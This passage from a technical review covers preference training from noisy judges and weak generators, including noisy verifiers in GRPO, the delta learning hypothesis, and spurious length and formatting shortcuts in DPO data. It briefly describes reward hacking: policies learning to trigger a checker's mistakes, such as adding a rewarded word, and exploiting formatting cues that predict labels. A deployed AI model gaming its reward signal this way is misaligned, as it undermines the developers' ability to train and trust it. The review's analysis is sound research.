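where $c$ is a constant. The noise rate appears only in the condition. As long as there is enough data to satisfy it, the error stays near zero, and when half the labels are wrong the policy ranks no better than chance. The number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$. By that scaling, a judge that is right 76 percent of the time requires about 3.7 times as many pairs as a perfect one, and a judge that is right 92 percent of the time requires about 1.4 times as many.

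In this theorem, $\gamma$ describes how clearly the model's internal representation distinguishes prompts that call for opposite answers. It therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and is different from the quality gap. But Im and Li also obtained nearly the same guarantee for labels whose error rate rises as the two responses get closer in reward, which resembles the bell-curve judge above. Both versions assume that errors are independent, which fails when a judge or a pair of generators has consistent habits.

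### Checkers that err at random

In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores, a checker can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, showed that one number determines the direction of learning when these errors are random:

$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

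If a checker accepts 90 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones, correct answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.3. Subtracting a baseline removes what the two averages have in common and leaves their difference, 0.6. A perfect checker would give a difference of 1, so the average policy gradient update is 0.6 times the size it would be with a perfect checker and points in the same direction.

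GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If $w$ is the share of the policy's answers that are wrong, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(w)$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, Rad and colleagues' simplified model gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(w)}\,w^2(1-w)^2.$$

When $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear. When $J$ is zero, the policy does not improve on average, and when $J$ is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Rad and colleagues conclude that, for positive $J$, noise affects how fast the policy learns but not the eventual outcome.

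The slowdown gets worse as training goes on. With the checker above, learning runs at 61 percent of its clean speed when half the answers are right, and at 39 percent when 95 percent are right. When a policy is nearly perfect, a perfect checker gives its answers nearly identical scores, so GRPO's divisor shrinks and enlarges the few useful differences. A checker that rejects some correct answers keeps the scores scattered, and the divisor stays large. In the long run, the error rate $w$ falls as $1/t^2$ if the checker never rejects a correct answer, but only as $1/t$ if it sometimes does. Cutting the error rate tenfold then takes ten times as long instead of about three times. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) reports that simple rule-based checkers tend to reject correct answers, while language model judges tend to accept wrong ones.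 The slowdown therefore matters most for rule-based checkers. Because training budgets are finite, slower learning can also mean a worse final model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reached that conclusion about random errors.

They also found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. A value of $J$ measured at the start of training can mislead because the policy may learn to cause the checker's mistakes. If the checker accepts any answer containing a certain word, a policy that learns to include that word in every answer drives $J$ to zero. In one experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), training collapsed when the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing "python", while moderate random noise only delayed learning.

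Errors that exist before training don't always grow in this way. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested policies from three model families on programming problems with weak test suites, which let some wrong programs pass. As the theory predicts for positive $J$, wrong programs that passed did not become more common in any family. But the theory also predicts that they will eventually disappear in all three, and they showed a declining trend in only one.

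### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

A developer can skip the judge and always mark the stronger generator's response as chosen. Some of those labels will be wrong, and both generators may be weaker than the policy. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that training on such pairs can still improve the policy, at least in logistic regression, a simple classifier that turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability.

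In the theoretical model, each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent numbers drawn from a bell curve. Its true label is 1 if $\langle\theta^*, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is an ideal set of weights. The error rate of a classifier with any other weights is their angle to $\theta^*$ in degrees divided by 180, so the classifier is always right at 0 degrees and is guessing at 90. The cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher (whose labels are chosen) and the worse teacher (whose labels are rejected) are $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$.

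Training makes the chosen label more likely and the rejected label less likely. When the teachers agree on an input, the two pushes cancel exactly. Only disagreements move the student, and averaged over all inputs they move it in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ has size $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better, however bad both teachers are. Imitating the better teacher alone would pull a stronger student down toward that teacher's level. Subtracting the worse teacher removes much of what the two share, leaving a push toward the truth and the errors they don't share.

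Whether those errors do more harm than the push does good depends on the condition

$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle \;>\; 0.$$

The gap between the teachers, $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, is multiplied by $1 - \alpha_0^2$, which measures the student's room for improvement and shrinks to zero as the student becomes perfect. In the other term, $e_0$ is the student's error, the part of its weights (scaled to length one) perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_v$ is the part of $v$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$. Their product is positive when the push strengthens the student's existing mistakes and negative when it weakens them.

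Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is right 80 percent of the time, with teachers that are right 70 and 60 percent of the time. The cosines are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful term is $0.28 \times 0.35$, or about 0.096. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the harmful term shrinks as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. In 2,000 dimensions, the harmful term is typically only about 0.013. Their more cautious bound guarantees that, above 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 percent of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

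Language models learn from much the same text, so their errors are probably correlated. In the example, $\kappa$ turns negative if the better teacher's error direction has a correlation above 0.25 with the student's while the worse teacher's has none. But if both teachers' error directions have the same positive correlation with the student's, the correlation helps, because the worse teacher has more of the student's error and subtracting its labels pushes the student away from that error. In this model, a weak generator that exaggerates the policy's own mistakes would therefore be a good source of rejected responses.

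Training also has to stop in time. The average step is always $v$, whatever the student has already learned, so the student's weights move in a straight line and eventually point almost exactly along $v$, including its errors. In the example, with the teachers' errors perpendicular to each other and to the student's, accuracy peaks at about 80.2 percent. It returns to 80 percent after twice as many steps and, if training continues indefinitely, falls toward 57 percent, below both teachers. With DPO, the decline need not be as severe, because the steps shrink as the policy gets the pairs right. In their proof, Geng and colleagues stop training well before the peak and use batches large enough to keep sampling error small.

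The theorem therefore shows that improvement is possible, but in this example the improvement is tiny. Replacing the worse teacher with one that guesses at random doubles the accuracy gap and quadruples the gain, raising the peak to about 80.8 percent.

### Errors that line up across the dataset

*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) studied a problem that can arise even when the chosen response is better in every pair. Two generators usually differ in habits as well as quality. For example, one may use more bold text or write longer answers. If the same generator always writes the chosen responses, its habits predict which response is labeled as chosen.

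Let $f$ be a spurious feature that a response either has or lacks, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of the chosen and rejected generators' responses that have it. Imagine a classifier that sees only this feature, picks the response that has it, and tosses a coin if both or neither do. Curci and colleagues' Proposition 1 gives its accuracy, in whichever direction works better, as

$$\text{Acc}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

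Suppose a formatting marker appears in 90 percent of chosen responses and 30 percent of rejected ones. Only the chosen response has it in $0.9 \times 0.7 = 63$ percent of pairs, and only the rejected one in $0.1 \times 0.3 = 3$ percent. In the remaining 34 percent, both responses have the marker or neither does, so the classifier guesses at random. It is right in $63 + 17 = 80$ percent of pairs without using the content. The proof assumes that the two generators write independently, but the formula holds even if they don't, because the classifier's accuracy above chance depends only on the difference between the two shares.

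Collecting more data does not help, because $p_c$ and $p_r$ are properties of the generators. Unlike random label errors, the marker's effect doesn't average out over many pairs, so a larger dataset only makes the pattern easier to learn.

An average over the whole dataset can also hide the problem. Suppose the marker appears in 90 percent of chosen and 30 percent of rejected responses to math prompts, and the shares are reversed for coding prompts. With equal numbers of math and coding prompts, the marker appears in 60 percent of both chosen and rejected responses and seems harmless. But a policy can distinguish math from code, so it can still use the marker to predict the label correctly 80 percent of the time. Curci and colleagues prove that the formula holds separately within any such group of prompts.

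A pool of generators can weaken the pattern. If the two generators vary from one example to the next, Proposition 2 replaces the fixed difference with its average:

$$\overline{\text{Acc}}_f = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,p_c - p_r\,]\,\big|.$$

If half the generator pairs have a difference of 0.6 and the other half have −0.4, the average is 0.1 and the marker predicts the label only 55 percent of the time. The marker doesn't predict the label at all if the choice depends only on real quality and the marker is unrelated to quality across the pool. The generators have to vary within each kind of prompt, because using one pair for all the math and another for all the code leaves each pair's shortcut in place.

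Using a pool of models doesn't remove traits that correlate with quality. If better models generally write longer answers, length will predict the label however many models are in the pool. Length will also predict the label if the judge favors longer answers, which violates the assumption that its choice depends only on quality. Including several sizes of one model family, as UltraFeedback does, partly addresses both problems.

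Both papers allow for errors that persist across the whole dataset. In Geng and colleagues' model, $v$ contains the same teacher errors however many examples the student trains on. These errors do little harm at first because they point in random directions among thousands, and training stops before they build up. But the policy can already produce a marker such as bold text, so a small change in its parameters may be enough to make it use the marker everywhere. Proposition 1 doesn't prove this will happen, because it describes the data and not the training. But DPO rewards any difference between chosen and rejected responses that the policy can learn.

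Pooling would also help in Geng and colleagues' model. If ten pairs of teachers with the same accuracies and unrelated errors take turns labelling the examples, their errors partly cancel while the push toward the truth stays the same size. In the 80 percent example, this raises the peak from 80.2 to about 81.7 percent, a bigger gain than from replacing the worse teacher with random guesses.

Adding a judge to a fixed pair of generators also weakens the shortcut, because the weaker generator sometimes wins. Suppose the stronger generator wins 80 percent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the marker. The marker then appears in 78 percent of chosen and 42 percent of rejected responses, and its accuracy in predicting the chosen response falls from 80 to 68 percent. If the developer then widens the quality gap by choosing a weaker second generator with the same formatting habits, the judge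 makes fewer mistakes, but the stronger generator wins more often, so the marker's accuracy rises back toward 80 percent.

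## Experiments with pairs from stronger and weaker generators

In theory, a policy can learn from two generators that are both worse than it is, but it can also pick up whatever traits distinguish them. Experiments on language models have produced both outcomes. Most of them use DPO and always label the larger model's response as chosen.

### Learning from worse responses

Geng and colleagues first tested the number of bolded sections in a response, which a program can count. When they asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, to include bolded sections, it wrote 5.9 on average. They then had the same model write versions with exactly two or three bolded sections. SFT on the three-section versions lowered the average to 4.4. DPO with three-section versions chosen over two-section ones raised the average to 81.1, while DPO with the two-section versions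 chosen lowered it to 1.1. DPO on pairs in which both versions had three sections hardly changed it.

A difference of one bolded section was enough to push the policy far beyond any response in the data, to 81 bolded sections. This was not an improvement, since nearly every word was in bold. The policy overshot because the pairs rewarded more sections and set no limit. Overshooting is harmless if the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in having fewer mistakes, but it is a problem if they differ in having more bold text.

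In a test of general response quality, Geng and colleagues started from UltraFeedback and removed every response from a model that human voters rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. SFT on the remaining chosen responses lowered the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the remaining pairs of chosen and rejected responses raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

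In a stricter test, the policy never saw a chosen response better than its own. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected ones. DPO improved scores on seven of the eight benchmarks and raised the average by 0.4 points. SFT on the policy's own responses lowered the average by 1.2 points, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it by 0.7. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the reversed run makes it more believable, because a general side effect of DPO training would also have raised the average with the labels reversed.

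The effects were much larger on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had been through SFT but not preference training. Its developers had built their preference data by having GPT-4o judge responses from a pool of strong models. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, replaced the pool with two small models from the same family, and dropped the GPT-4o judging, which they estimated had cost about $10,000. They averaged the results over 11 benchmarks.

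| Preference data | Average of the chosen generator | Average of the policy after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, judged by GPT-4o | several strong models | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the Tülu 3 data means little, since Geng and colleagues took the best of five random seeds, as the Tülu 3 developers also did. The six-point gain over the starting model is too large to come from picking a lucky seed. The gain also isn't limited to one starting model or one loss. Pairs from the same two Qwen generators raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 using that model's original preference data. SimPO, a loss related to DPO that uses no reference model, brought Tülu-3-8B-SFT to 62.4.

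The chosen generator was stronger on some tasks than its average suggests. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the competition problems in MATH, about twice the policy's 31.2, so part of the policy's 11-point gain there could come from imitating a model that was better at math. More than a third of the total gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges open-ended answers. The grade-school math problems in GSM8K are a cleaner test. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solved 66.2 percent of them and the policy 76.0 percent, yet the policy rose to 79.8 percent after training with that model's responses as the chosen ones.

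The larger model isn't better at everything, so the size rule can favor the worse response. Qwen 2.5 3B was easier to jailbreak than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and after DPO on their responses, the policy's score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that the reversed gap in jailbreak resistance caused the drop. It can't be the only cause, because the score also fell to 82.0 with the Llama generators, whose larger model was more resistant, and to 79.1 with the Tülu 3 data. They suspect that the prompts shared by all these datasets were partly responsible.

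The basic finding also holds for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nvidia's Nemotron-8B on math problems with two kinds of pairs. In the first kind, both responses came from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, and a correct answer was chosen over an incorrect one. In the second, a response from the small model s1-7B was chosen over one from s1-3B, without checking either answer. DPO improved the model by similar amounts with both kinds. SFT improved it when trained on the DeepSeek-R1 responses but made it worse when trained on the s1-7B responses.

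### How wide a gap, and how good a chosen response

To test how much the size of the quality gap matters, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, in all 21 possible ways. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the gap was the average difference in score between the two models in a pair. Tülu-3-8B-SFT improved more as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The Tülu 3 data, with its different generators and its judge, fell on the same curve. A developer who already has a gap of half a point would therefore gain little from using an even worse generator for the rejected responses.

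Two pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the policy worse. In both runs, the policy's probability of writing the chosen responses fell along with its probability of writing the rejected ones. DPO allows this because its loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected terms. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does the most harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because the policy is then unlearning good behavior. Another possibility is that the largest Qwen models write responses of similar quality, so the size rule mislabels many pairs. Neither explanation fits 32B over 14B very well, because those models are also close in size and far stronger than the policy, but that pairing did not push the policy below its starting score.

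The quality of the chosen response mattered too, up to a point. For each chosen generator, Geng and colleagues took the best result with any weaker partner. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was well below the policy's level, gave smaller gains than those from the 3B model, which was about level with it. Beyond that level, better chosen responses added little to DPO, whereas SFT kept improving as its data got better. Even so, the best DPO run with 3B responses as chosen gained more than SFT on 72B responses. (The policy had already been through SFT on strong data, which may have left little for more SFT to add.)

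Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion with the same starting model. They collected five responses to each prompt from several sources, used a reward model to sort them into best, high, medium, low and worst, and varied either the chosen or the rejected response while keeping the other at the same level. With UltraFeedback prompts and the worst response always rejected, raising the chosen response from low to best increased the AlpacaEval 2 score from 25.8 to 36.5. With the best response always chosen, lowering the rejected response from high to worst increased the score only from 33.6 to 36.5.

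They also built datasets in which they controlled the gap between chosen and rejected scores. Raising the average chosen score by 2.2 points on the reward model's scale, with almost the same gap, increased the AlpacaEval 2 score by 8.7 points. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 with identical chosen responses increased it by 1.4. That is about 4 benchmark points per point of chosen score and less than 1 per point of gap. In a second set of comparisons, with smaller gaps and lower scores, the figures were about 2.3 and 0.25.

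Pan and colleagues support the result with a formula for where DPO ends up if training runs to completion. Let $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ be the distributions of the chosen and the rejected responses. If the two responses in each pair are independent and the policy can represent any distribution, then the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

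With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_l$ cancel, and the policy becomes a copy of the chosen generator. An experiment by Pan and colleagues supported this fairly well. They kept the best responses as chosen and sampled the rejected ones from the policy as it trained. The policy scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for plain SFT on the same chosen responses.

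The formula allows a policy to do much better than its chosen examples when a weaker model writes the rejected responses. They nevertheless take the formula to mean that the chosen responses limit what DPO can achieve, and they call it unreasonable to expect such a gain. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the policy is right 80 percent of the time, the chosen generator 70 percent and the rejected generator 50 percent. With $\beta = 1$, the right answer gets a weight of $0.8 \times 0.7/0.5 = 1.12$ and the wrong one $0.2 \times 0.3/0.5 = 0.12$. The trained policy is then right about 90 percent of the time, well above the chosen generator's 70 percent.

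The same arithmetic applies to habits. If a formatting marker appears in 90 percent of chosen responses, 30 percent of rejected ones and half of the policy's own, DPO raises the policy's rate of using it to about 95 percent. Whether DPO improves the policy therefore depends on what the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ mostly reflects.

The experimental results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. Pan and colleagues accept that DPO has nothing to learn from when the two sides are nearly the same, and their smallest average gap was still 1.3 points. If the effect of the gap levels off early, as it did for Geng and colleagues, then experiments that stay above the threshold will find that the gap hardly matters. (The two groups used different scoring scales, so it isn't possible to check whether 1.3 points on one exceeds 0.55 on the other.)

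The two groups still disagree about whether improving the chosen responses keeps helping once they are better than the policy's own. Much of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmark. The 10.7-point rise on AlpacaEval 2 came with gains of only 1.1 points on GSM8K and 3.4 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Pan and colleagues picked each best response with a reward model, which probably gives high scores to many of the same qualities as the AlpacaEval judge. Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks, most of which check for a correct answer. Both groups' results support using strong responses, when a developer has access to them, as the chosen ones and the weaker generator's responses as the rejected ones.

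Lee and colleagues' experiments can't settle the question because they changed the gap and the quality of the chosen responses together. They always used s1-3B to generate the rejected responses, but used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones, up to Nemotron-49B. Scores on math, the subject of the training data, hardly changed. Scores on science questions and programming rose with the strength of the chosen generator, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the wider gap. But the gap widened only because the chosen responses improved, so the result could also support Pan and colleagues' view.

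### What the labels contribute

The size rule is only a guess about which response is better. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and its labels matched the rule 80.5 percent of the time. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, against 63.4 with the rule. The policy trained on GPT-4o's labels produced answers to the AlpacaEval prompts that were about 200 characters longer, and it scored lower on that benchmark, which corrects for length. Geng and colleagues attribute this to the known tendency of language model judges to prefer longer answers. GPT-4o's labels led to a higher score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions (62.4 against 57.7).

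Lee and colleagues tested how much it matters, for math problems, whether preference labels follow the correctness of the final answer. They used Nemotron-4B as the only generator, so that differences between models could not affect the result. From one set of 3,500 problems, they built pairs in all four combinations of correct and incorrect answers and trained Nemotron-8B on each. All four combinations raised the policy's math score from its starting point of about 71.1 percent, even when incorrect answers were chosen over correct ones. The score reached 73.0 percent with correct answers chosen over incorrect ones, and 71.9 percent, the lowest result, with incorrect answers on both sides.

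Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the final answer. That is plausible when both answers are right or both are wrong, since one chain of steps can still be clearer than the other. But it doesn't explain the reversed pairs well. A response with a wrong answer should contain worse reasoning on average, so training a model to prefer it should do harm, as reversing the labels did in both of Geng and colleagues' controlled tests. Some of the improvement probably comes from an effect that all four datasets share, such as a change in the length or format of the responses. If so, only the 1.1-point spread between the four results is evidence about the effect of the labels.

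The order was slightly different on science questions. Pairs with an incorrect rejected answer reached 57.3 and 57.1 percent, and pairs with a correct rejected answer reached 56.7 and 56.6 percent, whether the chosen answer was correct or incorrect. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may transfer to new subjects better than imitating correct solutions. The differences are less than one percentage point, so they are at most a hint that bad rejected responses have some value of their own.

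A developer can also keep the two generators and select individual pairs. Lee and colleagues call the difference between the two models the generator-level delta and the difference within one pair the sample-level delta. To measure the sample-level delta, they had GPT-OSS-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rate each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factuality, accuracy of calculation and step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before). The average difference in step coherence was 0.96 between s1-7B and s1-3B, and 2.0 between s1-32B and s1-3B.

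Using the pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B, the researchers trained on only the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps between the two responses. Training on the top 1,000 raised accuracy on hard math problems by up to 2.3 points. With the top 5,000, accuracy on those problems was within 0.65 points of the 60 percent reached with all 16,500 pairs. Step coherence was the most consistent criterion for picking pairs. The researchers compared these subsets with the full dataset but not with 5,000 random pairs, so the smaller sets may have worked partly because DPO needs fewer than 16,500 pairs, however they are chosen.

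### Length and style shortcuts

Curci and colleagues tested the size rule on a wider range of models and found that it mostly failed. They started from the preference dataset for OLMo2-1B-SFT, another open model from the Allen Institute. The dataset contains responses from many models, ranked by a judge. They kept the prompts but replaced all the responses with those of a single pair of generators, and always marked the larger model's response as chosen. They repeated this with five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

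The original judged data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT by 4.80 points on an average of four benchmarks. The five single pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best raised it by only 0.67. Curci and colleagues also trained six released chat models, from 1.5B to 8B, on the judged data and on pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B. The judged data improved all six, by about 2.2 points on average. The single pair improved three of them by less than the judged data had and made the other three worse.

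They attribute the failure to spurious features such as length and formatting, of which length is the easiest to check. In the Qwen3 data, the chosen response was longer in about 82 percent of pairs, typically by more than 500 characters, and in the Gemma 2 data it was longer in 87 percent. A policy could fit most of those labels by learning to write longer responses. In the judged data, the chosen response was longer in 55 percent of pairs, so length barely predicted which response was chosen.

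However, length can't be the main cause. In the two OLMo 2 datasets, the chosen response was longer in only 48 and 44 percent of pairs, yet two of OLMo2-1B-SFT's three negative results came from training on them. Its only two gains came from the Qwen3 datasets, which had a strong length bias. The DPO loss also divided each response's log-probability ratio by its length, which reduces the incentive to write longer responses.

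Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting. They recorded 11 surface features of responses to GSM8K problems, such as bold text, bullet points, numbered lists and a box around the final answer, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using only those features. They report its AUROC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly drawn chosen response above a randomly drawn rejected one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The classifier reached 83 percent on one dataset and 100 percent on another, where formatting alone identified the generator every time.

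The policy's behavior during training was consistent with learning a shortcut. Reward accuracy is the share of training pairs for which the policy's implicit reward is higher for the chosen response. Training on single pairs gave about 27 percent higher reward accuracy than training on the judged data, but lower benchmark scores. Curci and colleagues describe this as reward hacking.

This evidence is suggestive but has an obvious alternative explanation. Curci and colleagues reason that the prompts and the difference in quality were the same in both settings, so any difference in reward accuracy must come from shortcuts. But they had replaced all the responses, and the difference in quality between Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B may not match the difference between two responses from the judged pool. A policy can easily tell very good responses from very bad ones, and a judge's mistakes are hard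 to fit, so reward accuracy could be higher for single pairs even without formatting differences. The classifier shows that a shortcut was available, at least for math problems, but not that the policy used it. Curci and colleagues say that removing the features during training would establish the cause, but that this is impractical when the relevant features vary from one kind of prompt to another.

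Instead they tested their theory's prediction that more generators should weaken the shortcut even without a judge. They sorted nine models into high, middle and low tiers by benchmark scores, then drew each pair from two different tiers and marked the response from the higher tier as chosen. The table gives the change in average benchmark score for the four models they trained this way.

| Trained model | Single pairs, average of five | Nine generators, no judge | Judged pool |
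|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B-it | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine generators reduced the shortfall by a bit more than a third for two of the models, by about a sixth for Qwen1.5-4B-Chat and not at all for Mistral. Much of the gain came from IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit. Qwen1.5-4B-Chat gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost 3.1 on GSM8K. IFEval was also one of the three benchmarks that Curci and colleagues used to assign the tiers. No test questions leaked into the training data, but choosing generators that follow instructions well would probably raise IFEval scores even with only two generators.

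The design also left part of the shortcut in place. Only the middle-tier models wrote both chosen and rejected responses. High-tier models wrote only chosen responses and low-tier models wrote only rejected ones, so their habits still predicted the label. This could explain why the recovery was partial, but the judge's ranking of individual responses could equally explain the remaining gap, and this experiment can't distinguish the two.

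### Why the results conflict

The most direct contradiction is between the results for OLMo2-1B-SFT, which gained nothing from single pairs, and those for the larger OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which gained as much from single pairs as from judged data. Many details of the experiments were the same or similar.

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained from an SFT stage | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, OLMo-2-7B-SFT | OLMo2-1B-SFT |
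| Generators | Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, mostly small | Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2, up to 32B |
| Prompts | Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 preference data | OLMo 2 preference data |
| Loss | DPO normalised by length, $\beta$ of 5 or 10 | the same |
| Training | batches of 32, over 3,000 steps | batches of 128, 1,000 steps |
| Choice of final run | best of five seeds for the top result | separate validation benchmarks |

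The loss and the prompts can't explain much. Sampling temperature is also an unlikely cause. Curci and colleagues sampled at 0.2, and a low temperature makes a generator's habits more regular and so easier to exploit. But Geng and colleagues generated their Llama 3.2 pairs with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, and those pairs still raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score by almost four points.

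The starting model matters more. Curci and colleagues' other results are for released chat models, and single pairs helped such models little in either paper. Geng and colleagues got 0.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the four chat models that Curci and colleagues trained on all five pairs gained 0.1 to 0.8 on average. The large gains from single pairs were on 7B and 8B models straight from SFT. This explains only part of the disagreement, because the judged pool helped most of the chat models, and OLMo2-1B-SFT also came straight from SFT.

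The choice of which model's responses to reject may explain why some pairs made OLMo2-1B-SFT worse. Two of the five pairs rejected responses from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished model that the OLMo developers made from OLMo2-1B-SFT. It solves 67 percent of GSM8K problems, against 52 percent for the policy. A third pair rejected responses from Gemma2-9B, which solves 80 percent. These three pairs gave negative results, while the two that rejected Qwen3-0.6B's responses gave small gains. The pattern fits Geng and colleagues' guess that learning to avoid responses better than its own can harm a policy. But five results are very few, and even the two better pairs fell about four points short of the judged data.

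Training settings may also have affected the results. Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data often caused severe damage at learning rates that worked for the judged data, so they extended their search to lower rates. At the lowest of these rates, a policy barely changes over 1,000 steps. After training on pairs from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, Mistral-7B-Instruct had the same score as before on four of seven benchmarks, although two others shifted by 3 and 4 points. Some of the near-zero averages may therefore come from runs in which the model learned very little. Geng and colleagues trained with smaller batches for at least three times as many steps. Sensitivity to the learning rate is still a drawback of single-pair data, whatever its cause.

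Part of the difficulty is that Curci and colleagues' judged data differs from the single pairs in two ways. It comes from many generators, and a judge ranks the individual responses. Geng and colleagues changed only the ranking, by having GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs. GPT-4o reversed 19.5 percent of the labels, so any habit unrelated to its verdicts lost 39 percent of its advantage over chance in predicting the label. If such habits had been holding the policy back, the new labels should have helped, but the average score fell slightly. Lee and colleagues' results also count against the idea that single pairs generally fail. They paired Nemotron-49B with s1-3B, two models from different families whose styles presumably differ a great deal, and Nemotron-8B still improved on science questions and code when trained on their responses.

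The risk of shortcuts therefore seems to depend on the generators and the policy, but there isn't yet enough evidence to predict when shortcuts will dominate. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen 2.5 pairs that worked for the 7B model would show whether the policy or the generators caused the different results. Having a judge relabel Curci and colleagues' single pairs would separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the pool.

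## Experiments that vary the judge

In most of the experiments on paired generators, the larger model's response always counted as the better one, so no judge compared individual responses. Other experiments vary the judge, or how much stronger it is than the generator. In these, the judge's size matters less than whether it can tell apart the particular responses it compares.

### A judge that could write the answers

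In 2023, open models fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's responses improved a lot when they were then trained on GPT-4's feedback. Sharma and colleagues suspected that much of the improvement came from GPT-4 being a better model than GPT-3.5.

The prompts came from ShareGPT, a dataset whose responses come from GPT-3.5. The base models (models with only pretraining) came from several families, including Llama and Mistral. In the feedback pipeline, SFT used 10 percent of the prompts, because Llama 7B gained little from SFT on more of them. For each of the other prompts, GPT-4 or Claude compared a response from the model that had written the demonstrations with one from the policy, and DPO trained the policy on the verdicts. The other pipeline used all the prompts for SFT and had no judge.

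The test was AlpacaEval, which measures how often an evaluator prefers the policy's answer to that of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. Sharma and colleagues used the same model as the judge in training and the evaluator in the test, and gave it the same instructions in both roles. This should have favored the feedback pipeline, because it trains the policy on the preferences that the test measures.

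When GPT-3.5 wrote the demonstrations, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude raised the win rate substantially, in some cases by more than 10 percentage points, though Llama 7B gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT on responses from GPT-4 or Claude, without any feedback, did at least as well for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged, the feedback added little or nothing to plain SFT.

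The formula for the policy that DPO converges to suggests a reason. If one response in each pair comes from GPT-4 and the other from a much weaker policy, GPT-4 presumably picks its own response almost every time. With $\beta = 1$, DPO then trains the policy to copy GPT-4, which is also the aim of SFT. When GPT-3.5 wrote the response instead, the two responses were probably closer in quality, and GPT-4's verdicts contained information that the policy could not get by imitating GPT-3.5.

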